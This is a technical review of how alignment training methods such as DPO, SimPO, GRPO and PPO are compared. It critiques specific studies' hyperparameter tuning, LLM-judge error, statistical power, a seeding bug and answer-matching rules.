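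The range of values tried matters as well as the number of runs. The lowest β for DPO in those ranges was 0.01, but Gorbatovski and colleagues went down to 0.001 on a similar 8B model and found that DPO did best at 0.003. In the 2024 experiments on Llama 3 8B, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of DPO (18.2%), IPO (14.4%) and ORPO, a loss built on odds ratios (12.2%). In the 2026 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, all four methods scored between 26.8% and 28.3%. This change can't be attributed to wider tuning alone, because the later experiments also used a newer base model and a modified form of ORPO.

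Giving every method the same hyperparameter values doesn't mean they are equally well tuned. *GAW-PO* (2026) ran both DPO and IPO at a β of 0.1, because the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. But in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiments, IPO worked best at 0.001. IPO's target gap between the two answers is 1/(2β), so it is 500 at that value and 5 at 0.1. A β of 0.1 can be a poor choice for DPO too. In one test in *TGDPO* (2025), lowering it to 0.01 raised DPO's score from 34.8 to 41.7.

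Pretraining research has the same problem. Several papers claimed that new optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates) train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed that changing only AdamW's learning rate could double its speed compared with a widely used baseline recipe. After they tuned every optimizer, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for a 1.2B-parameter model.

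### Seventeen algorithms with 27 settings each

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave each of 17 algorithms the same search budget. The team, mostly from Google, did more than 3,500 training runs, all on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers, the second using Anthropic's preference data. A 2B reward model scored the outputs. For summaries, the team also tried a rule-based reward that favored word overlap with a human-written summary and penalized length.

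For every algorithm, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to that algorithm, or 27 combinations in total. They chose the settings after talking with the methods' inventors, a sensible way to tune unfamiliar methods because the inventors know which settings matter.

The team used reward and word overlap to choose the best runs. Reward alone would have been misleading because some policies earned high rewards after mode collapse, in which a model repeats the same output. One failed summary consists of the fragment "increa" repeated dozens of times. A larger search can make this problem worse, since the run with the highest reward may be the one that best exploits the reward model's errors. The team therefore also had a 7B Gemma model compare each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. The table shows how often Gemma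 preferred the policy's answers.

| Algorithm | Summaries (%) | Helpful and harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 |

REINFORCE makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward, and the baseline version first subtracts the expected reward. Best-of-n cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several sampled answers. Spangher and colleagues put REINFORCE and best-of-n cloning in their top group, along with GRPO, DPO and IPO. But only GRPO, DPO and the two forms of REINFORCE did well on both tasks, and IPO was no better than the SFT model on the second.

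PPO's weak result is consistent with the earlier experiments in which it beat DPO. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, so it shared PPO's main advantage. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, specifically for PPO. They didn't vary batch size or the other two settings that had fixed PPO's poor results on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

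The search range was also too narrow for many algorithms. Most did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so an even lower one might have been better. Mahadik and colleagues recommend extending the range whenever the best value is at its edge. Without this step, giving every method the same number of runs favors those whose best settings happen to lie inside the grid.

### Why 200 prompts were too few

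Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts per comparison using a standard power calculation. Suppose a policy truly beats the SFT model 60% of the time, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of telling this from 50%. Each verdict is a win or a loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a win rate from $n$ prompts has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The 10-point difference must be 2.80 standard errors, as in the earlier calculation for training runs:

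$$n = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 = 196$$

This assumes a judge that is always right, but theirs was right only 70% of the time. If a judge is right with probability $a$ whichever answer is better, a true win rate $w$ appears on average as

$$a\,w + (1-a)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $a$ = 0.7, a true 60% appears as 54%. The difference from 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4, so the experimenter needs 2.5² = 6.25 times as many prompts.

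| Judge accuracy | A true 60% appears as | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 196 |
| 90% | 58% | 306 |
| 80% | 56% | 544 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,225 |
| 65% | 53% | 2,178 |

With 200 prompts and a judge that is right 70% of the time, a policy must truly win about 75% of the time to have an 80% chance of passing the test. Ranking the policies against each other is harder, because the standard error of the difference between two of the win rates above is about 4.5 points if their errors are independent. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is therefore convincing, but its 6-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance.

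GRPO's 75% is also surprising because a judge that is 70% accurate, whichever response is better, would give a 70% win rate on average even to a policy that always wins. The extra 5 points could be luck, since they are only about 1.5 standard errors. Or the judge may make more errors in one direction than the other, for example by favoring a style that training made more common.

Judge errors that differ between methods are more dangerous than random ones because adding prompts doesn't remove them. Suppose method A truly beats the SFT model 60% of the time and the judge is right 70% of the time, so A appears to win 54% of the time. Method B truly wins 55% of the time but writes longer answers, which the judge is biased toward. The judge correctly labels 80% of B's real wins but only 60% of its real losses. B then appears to win 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 62% of the time, which puts the worse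 method 8 points ahead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. The paper measured judge quality with Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models confidently favored the wrong model.

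An experimenter who has human labels for some of the answers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula. If $\hat p$ is the observed win rate, $q_1$ the share of real wins that the judge recognizes and $q_0$ the share of real losses, the corrected win rate is

$$\hat w = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

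For method B this gives (0.62 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.6 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.55, the true value. The denominator is J, which is small for a weak judge, so small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that with real judges this formula gave intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which are useless for comparing methods. Other estimators in the paper gave narrower intervals.

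Using a more accurate judge is better than taking several votes from a weak one, which helps little because a weak judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised a 1.7B judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Eight losses in one form

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared fewer methods but tuned them more finely. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with eight direct alignment losses, four pairwise and four pointwise. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately.

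ORPO and ASFT didn't fit the usual procedure. Their inventors had designed them to start from the base model and do SFT and preference training in one stage, with no β. Both losses use the log odds of an answer,

$$o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean). Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate first stage and multiplied the log odds by β. For one pair, the new losses are

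$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,o(y_w) - o(y_l)\,]\big)$$

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,o(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\,o(y_l)\big)$$

Setting β to 1 recovers the preference part of the original losses. Since $\sigma(o(y))$ equals $p(y)$, the ASFT loss at β = 1 is $-\log p(y_w) - \log(1-p(y_l))$. Its first term already trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, so a separate SFT term is probably unnecessary.

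Moving SFT to its own stage helped ORPO much more than ASFT. In a first experiment with the 8B model, ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, level with DPO's 23.4%, while ASFT's rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%. In the main 8B experiment, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, so an experimenter who had left β at 1 would have concluded that ASFT barely works on that task.

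The plan was to test at least six values of β with four learning rates for every loss, but the 8B searches weren't quite equal. SimPO had only one learning rate (7 runs), DPO and IPO had three (18 runs each), and the pointwise losses had 24 to 36 runs each. The extra runs should have helped the pointwise losses, so the unequal tuning can't explain why they performed worse.

The limits of the grid are a more serious concern. At 8B, three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so they might have improved at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate and might also have improved with a wider range.

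### Where the differences appeared

The table shows the results. For Reddit summaries, GPT-4o compared the policy's summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The chat columns show the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, after SFT on the UltraChat dataset and preference training on UltraFeedback. The math column shows the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks that need no judge.

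| Loss | Reddit, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
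| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On Reddit summaries, every loss except ASFT won more than 90% of the time, and the order of the others is mostly noise. It would take roughly 6,000 posts instead of 500 to reliably tell APO-Zero's 92.6% from DPO's 91.2%. At 8B, by contrast, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss by at least 3.6 points. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B in all three scores the team measured.

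The results for 3B chat were mixed. On average, the pairwise losses led by only 0.5 points in the length-controlled win rate and by practically nothing on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. But they led by about 1.5 points in the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, and on both, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the split with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. If the type of loss made no difference, each division would be equally likely to give the largest lead. The actual division gave the largest lead on all four chat measures at 8B, so the p-value for each is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, however large the gap. The four results aren't independent, because they come from the same trained models. The test also doesn't account for variation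 between training seeds, and each point in the search was a single run.

The eight losses differ in more than their type, so comparing the groups is an imperfect test of type. A cleaner test keeps the way of scoring an answer fixed and changes only whether the loss uses the difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this test on the math task with two more scores, one from AlphaPO and one from forward-KL f-DPO, a variant of DPO.

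| Score used in the loss | Qwen 7B, pairwise | Qwen 7B, pointwise | Qwen 14B, pairwise | Qwen 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Pairwise won all four comparisons, and its leads were larger at 14B. For the original eight losses, the average pairwise lead on math was also larger at 14B (1.5 points) than at 7B (0.8 points).

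But the results don't fully support the conclusion that the score is secondary. At 14B, the pairwise forward-KL loss did worse than all four original pointwise losses. The scores used in DPO and ORPO work about equally well, but a bad score hurts performance more than the wrong type of loss does.

The split also depended on the amount of SFT data. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the 8B experiment after SFT on smaller parts of UltraChat. With 5 to 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score, but with only 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. This reversal may come partly from tuning, because Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best after full SFT.

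### Why difficulty might matter

According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the type of loss matters most on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model. Their explanation starts from the fact that a pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while an ASFT-type loss depends on each score separately. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a 1. If both scores fall by 2, the pairwise loss doesn't change, but the ASFT-type loss (with β = 1) falls from 1.36 to 0.63, even though the model ranks the answers no better than before.

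Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down. If the task is very hard for the model, neither type of loss can teach it to rank the difficult pairs. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity to shift the scores and rank the pairs. On tasks of medium difficulty, shifting the scores takes capacity that the model could have used to rank difficult pairs, so pairwise losses do better.

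Gorbatovski and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation. They trained networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, and raised both numbers for half of the prompts. Across 1,000 seeds, the two types of loss did about equally well with one unit, pairwise losses did better with three, and the difference disappeared above four. When they didn't raise any numbers, the two types tied at every size.

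The evidence from real language models is weaker. Nobody measured difficulty separately from the results, so the researchers could label a task "intermediate" after seeing a gap. The account also predicts that the gap will close again for a large enough model, but the gap was still growing between 7B and 14B parameters, the largest size tested.

Part of the pattern also comes from the win-rate scale, which compresses real differences near 0% and 100%. If the pairwise losses had the same advantage in Bradley-Terry score in every setting, their 5.1-point average lead in 8B chat would shrink to about 2.9 points at the 3B model's low win rates and about 2 points on Reddit summaries. The actual leads were 0.5 and 0.4 points, so compression probably isn't the whole explanation.

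An experimenter should check that a task can separate methods before using it to compare them, because a tie among methods that all score 91% is very weak evidence that they are equally good. A short pilot with the SFT model and one well-tuned method shows whether scores are close to the floor or the ceiling. If they are, an easier or harder task, or a different opponent for the win rate, will be more informative.

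### Best score or typical score

Reporting only the best run from a search favors methods that are sensitive to their settings. Suppose one method scores between 24 and 26 at every setting and another between 10 and 27. The second has the higher best score, but someone who can do only a few runs should choose the first. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that lowering β improved DPO's average result but made its results more variable, and it recommended SimPO as a starting point partly because SimPO's scores varied less.

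Gorbatovski and colleagues addressed the objection by averaging the scores from each loss's three best settings. In 8B chat, the pairwise losses averaged 25.7 to 27.1 and the pointwise losses 20.3 to 22.8, so a single lucky run can't explain the gap between the groups. The ranking within the pairwise group was less stable. ORPO had the highest single score, 28.3, but its average of 25.7 put it fourth, behind IPO, SimPO and DPO.

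This check addresses only part of the objection, because the three best of 18 or 24 runs show how a method performs after a long search, not how it performs for someone who tries two or three settings. Experimenters could also report the expected best score after one, three, ten or more runs, which they can calculate from a completed search without new training. They should keep the prompts used for choosing settings out of the final comparison.

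### What a fair search costs

Each run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so a search over 24 settings took 24 to 48 GPU-days for one loss on one model. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days. Mahadik and colleagues found that tuning each method once on a small model and reusing the settings often fails, although it would take much less compute. They ranked the same nine DPO settings on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. The chat rankings for the two smallest models were negatively correlated with those for the three larger ones.

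Settings didn't transfer well between datasets either. At 8B and 14B, the setting that did best after training on Dolci, a preference dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, was the worst of the nine after training on UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, so some of these reversals may be noise. Still, to test whether a result holds when the model size or data changes, an experimenter should retune every method after each change.

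Short runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, and the correlation was lowest for the 14B model. Running 24 settings to that point and finishing only the best three would take as much compute as 9.3 full runs. Choosing settings by their loss on held-out preference pairs would take even less compute, but it picked the worst setting for chat at 0.6B and was not close to the best at any size.

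Experimenters can use short runs to narrow down each method's settings, but short runs are less reliable for choosing between methods. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls toward the end of training, so the optimizer that is ahead early may finish behind. Experimenters should therefore compare methods only after full training.

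## The same methods at four model sizes: a ranking that reversed

Spangher and colleagues ranked 17 methods on 2B models, so they didn't test whether the ranking holds at other sizes. Li compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and concluded that rankings reverse as models grow. Among the offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, SimPO was the worst at 1.5B and the best at 7B, solving 38.7% of the GSM8K math problems at the smaller size and 85.8% at the larger.

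The project took about 240 training runs and 235 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. Malik and colleagues used more than three times as much computing time for a single PPO run.

### Eight methods in one framework

Li ran every method with the same software, optimizer, and code for loading data and scoring answers. The training problems came from GSM8K. SFT used the benchmark's reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of model-written answers. KTO, one of the preference methods, needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are online methods related to GRPO.

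| Percent correct on GSM8K | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

The online methods needed two GPUs per run, and Li tested them only at the two smaller sizes. The reversal therefore concerns only offline methods. The prompts also differed by model size, with no worked examples for the 0.5B models and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

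### Right answers in the wrong format

Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7%, far below the 1.5B model's 31.2%. Li's main scores use strict matching, which accepts a number only in the benchmark's required format. With flexible matching, which looks for the number elsewhere in the output, the same 3B model scored 62.9%, so strict matching had rejected most of its correct answers because of their format.

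The table compares the two rules. Its scores come from Li's original runs, so some differ slightly from those above.

| | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
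| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, whether training helped depends on the matching rule. SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible score by 19.

At 7B, SimPO falls from first place to fourth of five under flexible matching. It also trails DPO at all three sizes, by 6.8, 2.4 and 4.0 points. But SFT's ranking reverses under both matching rules, from best of the five methods at 1.5B to worst at 7B. Under flexible matching, DPO goes from 5.8 points behind SFT to 4.7 points ahead.

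Flexible matching has its own errors. SimPO's strict score at 7B is 4.9 points higher than its flexible score, although a looser rule should normally accept more answers. Li takes this as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. But the flexible rule may be picking up the last number in the output, while the SimPO model keeps writing after it has answered. If so, the flexible score is too low, and neither score shows whether SimPO or DPO solved more problems. The two methods' strict scores differ by only 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 on 1,319 test problems.

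### The missing cell and the moving baseline

Li didn't have the hardware to fully train the 7B model, so all the 7B runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Li fully trained the smaller models in the main table. Size and training type therefore changed together, and either could have caused the reversal. To separate them, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA.

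| | 3B, full training | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA | 7B, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.4 | 18.0 | 76.4 | not run |
| DPO | 14.4 | 16.0 | 83.9 | not run |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 6.9 | 85.8 | not run |

LoRA made little difference at 3B, so Li argues that it is unlikely to explain the reversal at 7B. This is plausible, but it assumes that the effect of LoRA doesn't depend on model size, which only the missing column could test.

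The 3B scores are also weak evidence for the argument, because they depend mostly on answer format and most come from a single run. Two of the LoRA scores, 18.04 for SFT and 6.90 for SimPO, match the original full-training scores to the second decimal. That may be a coincidence, or the same run may have been recorded under both labels. LoRA runs at 1.5B would have been a better check, since format matters much less at that size, and they would have taken minutes.

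The training times suggest that something else may also have changed. SFT took 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B, although the 7B model is only a little over twice as large and Li lists the same training length for both.

Li attributes the rise in scores from 3B to 7B to scale. With LoRA, DPO's score rose by 67.9 points. But the untrained model's score rose by 65.1 points, so DPO itself contributed only 2.7 points more at 7B than at 3B. The gain over the untrained model is the better measure of what a method does:

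| Gain over the untrained model, with LoRA | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +5.3 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | −3.8 | +10.0 |

Li also ranks design decisions by how much they matter and puts scale first, at about 50 points. Most of that gap already existed between Qwen's models before Li trained them, so it is weak evidence of how size changes the effect of an alignment method.

### One learning rate for every method and size

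Li trained every method at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Meng and colleagues, who invented SimPO, found that the best learning rate differs between methods and tuned it separately for each one. They also set β for SimPO between 2.0 and 2.5, while Li set it to 0.1.

To see what this changes, let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. SimPO's loss for one pair is

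$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)$$

and the strength with which training pushes the two answers apart is the size of its slope,

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

The pair reaches its target margin when $\Delta = \gamma/\beta$. Meng and colleagues used ratios between 0.12 and 0.8 in their four settings, while Li's γ of 0.5 makes the ratio 5. To reach the margin at a ratio of 0.8, the preferred answer's tokens must be about 2.2 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on a geometric average, compared with about 148 times at a ratio of 5.

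The push also hardly weakens as a pair's gap widens. With Li's values, a pair with a gap of 2 still gets 92% of the push that a tied pair gets. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, which Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B Base, the same pair gets about 6%. Their version concentrates on pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order, while Li's keeps widening gaps that are already wide. SimPO's 38.7% at 1.5B is therefore not a fair measure of the method. Only a new run could show how much better it would do with the usual settings.

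Poor settings can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO had the best strict score at 7B with the same β. But the best settings can change with size. In the DPO experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the preferred learning rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell through 14B. The best setting at 1.7B was the worst of the nine shared settings at 4B. A fixed learning rate may be close to a method's best at one size and far from it at another, so a ranking can reverse even if the methods would keep the same order when well tuned.

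SimPO also doesn't consistently beat DPO on GSM8K with other models. Meng and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general chat data, tuning both methods for each model. On GSM8K, SimPO led by less than a point on two models and trailed by 5.1 and 7.1 points on the other two. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on math and also found SimPO slightly behind DPO.

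### Repeated runs that were copies

Li ran most offline methods with two or three seeds, then discovered that runs differing only in seed were identical. Li's code shuffled the training data with DistributedSampler, a component of the PyTorch library, but never passed it a seed, so it used its default of 0 every time. With the same starting weights and the same data order, these runs made the same updates. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% under all three seeds.

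Li fixed the bug and retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B. The three new DPO runs scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2, all below the original 51.2. SimPO scored 36.9, 38.1 and 41.1, compared with 43.4 originally. The order of the five methods stayed the same. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5 and 12.4, a 4-point difference due to chance alone.

Li didn't rerun the 7B models, so the 7B column of the main table has only one independent run per method. The "±0.0" that Li prints beside several of those scores comes from the bug and doesn't measure how stable the methods are. Experimenters can catch this kind of error by comparing the training losses of two runs with different seeds. If the losses match to the last digit, the seed has no effect.

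### Did none of 20 variants beat DPO?

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five seeds for each. The table shows the top four, plain DPO and the bottom two. The p-values come from comparing each loss with DPO.

| Loss | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
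| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO and DPOP would pass the usual 5% test if each were the only comparison, but Li made 19. If all the losses were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

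The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With $m$ tests, each at a threshold of $\alpha/m$, the chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le m \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

This holds even when the tests aren't independent, and these aren't, because all 19 use the same five DPO runs. The corrected threshold is 0.05/19, or 0.0026, and only SimPO's p-value falls below it. The less strict Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections would give the same result. Li therefore reports that no variant significantly improves on DPO and advises practitioners to use plain DPO.

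The correction is appropriate, but failing to find a difference is only informative if the experiment could have found one. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. The actual power is far lower. For five runs per arm, the sample-size formula from the first section gives a detectable difference of

$$d = 2.80\,s\sqrt{2/5} = 1.77\,s$$

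Using a t-test raises the detectable difference to about 2 standard deviations, or 4.6 points given DPO's standard deviation of 2.3. Correcting for multiple tests raises it further, to about 3.4 standard deviations, or 7.7 points.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Power at p < 0.05 | Power at p < 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 79% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 45% |

ORPO's lead was 2.5 standard deviations. If that were its true advantage, the experiment would have failed to detect it more than half the time. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take about 81 runs per arm for a single comparison, or 153 with the correction.

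The average scores vary too much for chance alone to explain, although Li describes the variants' gains over DPO as noise. If all the losses were equally good, the five-run averages would have a variance of about 1.1. Even without the two worst losses, the remaining 18 averages have a variance of 5.8, about five times as much. The losses therefore did differ at these settings, but the experiment was too small to establish which ones beat DPO. More DPO runs would have helped, since every comparison used them. With the same 100 runs, giving DPO 24 and each of the other losses four would have cut the standard error of each comparison by about 15%.

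All of this assumes that the five runs of each loss differed, which isn't clear. According to Li's appendix, 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values under all five seeds, as would happen with the sampler bug. Identical training should produce identical scores, since Li always had the models output the most likely next token. Yet the results table gives every loss a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li may have rerun the experiment after fixing the bug and kept an outdated description. Otherwise, the source of the variation is unknown and the p-values mean little.

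Tuning is a problem here as well. Li reports using each method's published default settings, but SimPO's β was at most a twentieth of the published value, so the experiment's only significant result may come from an unsuitable setting.

### From GSM8K to MATH

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Their scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, from 26.5% to 27.0%. Li notes that SimPO rose from last to second, but the order on MATH is probably noise, because a score on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

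The tie doesn't necessarily mean that the methods are equally good at teaching harder math, because Li trained the models only on GSM8K problems. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the untrained model averaged 59.3%. The training seems to have had almost no effect outside GSM8K, so the methods would have tied even if some were better teachers than others.

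### What is left of the reversal

SFT's fall from first to last is the best-supported part of the result. It appears under both matching rules and is probably too large to be test noise. But model size may not be the cause. LoRA, the fixed learning rate and the training data could all have contributed. SFT imitated GSM8K's reference solutions, which may teach a 1.5B model a lot but add little for a 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems. The preference methods learned from model-written answers instead.

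One counterexample is enough to show that a ranking from small models may not hold at larger sizes, so Li's advice to test methods at the intended model size is sound. The recommendation to choose SimPO for models of 7B and above has much weaker support because it is based on one run, one matching rule and a 2-point lead over DPO.

### Forecasting a ranking from training curves

Testing at full size is often too expensive, so experimenters would like to forecast the ranking from smaller models. On Li's scores, a simple forecast fails badly. SimPO trailed SFT by 7.9, 15.7 and 11.5 points at the three smaller sizes. A straight line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts that SimPO will trail by about 16 points at 7B, but SimPO led by 9.4 points.

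Forecasts have worked better along a different axis, the amount of computing spent on training one model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each method's progress:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

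Here $C$ is the compute used so far and $R$ is the share of correct answers on held-out problems. $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve measures separately how fast a method learns and how high its ceiling is. In the fits for two batch sizes on an 8B model, the smaller batch learned faster but had a lower ceiling. A batch of 512 answers had a ceiling of 0.605 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,818 GPU-hours, while a batch of 2,048 had a ceiling of 0.645 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,909. The table shows the scores these curves give, assuming that both runs started at 0.30.

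| GPU-hours | Batch of 512 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The larger batch has the higher fitted ceiling and does better in the long run, but someone who compared final scores after 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller one.

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and continuing the runs to 16,000. The later scores followed the curves closely. In their largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours also predicted the score at 100,000. They trained one recipe three times to determine how large a difference in ceilings is meaningful, and settled on a margin of 0.02. If two methods' ceilings differ by less than that, they refit both curves with a shared ceiling and compare their steepness.

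A smooth curve fitted to earlier scores can predict later ones only while training stays stable. It can't predict a collapse like that of the GRPO recipe, which became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more answers ran past the length limit.

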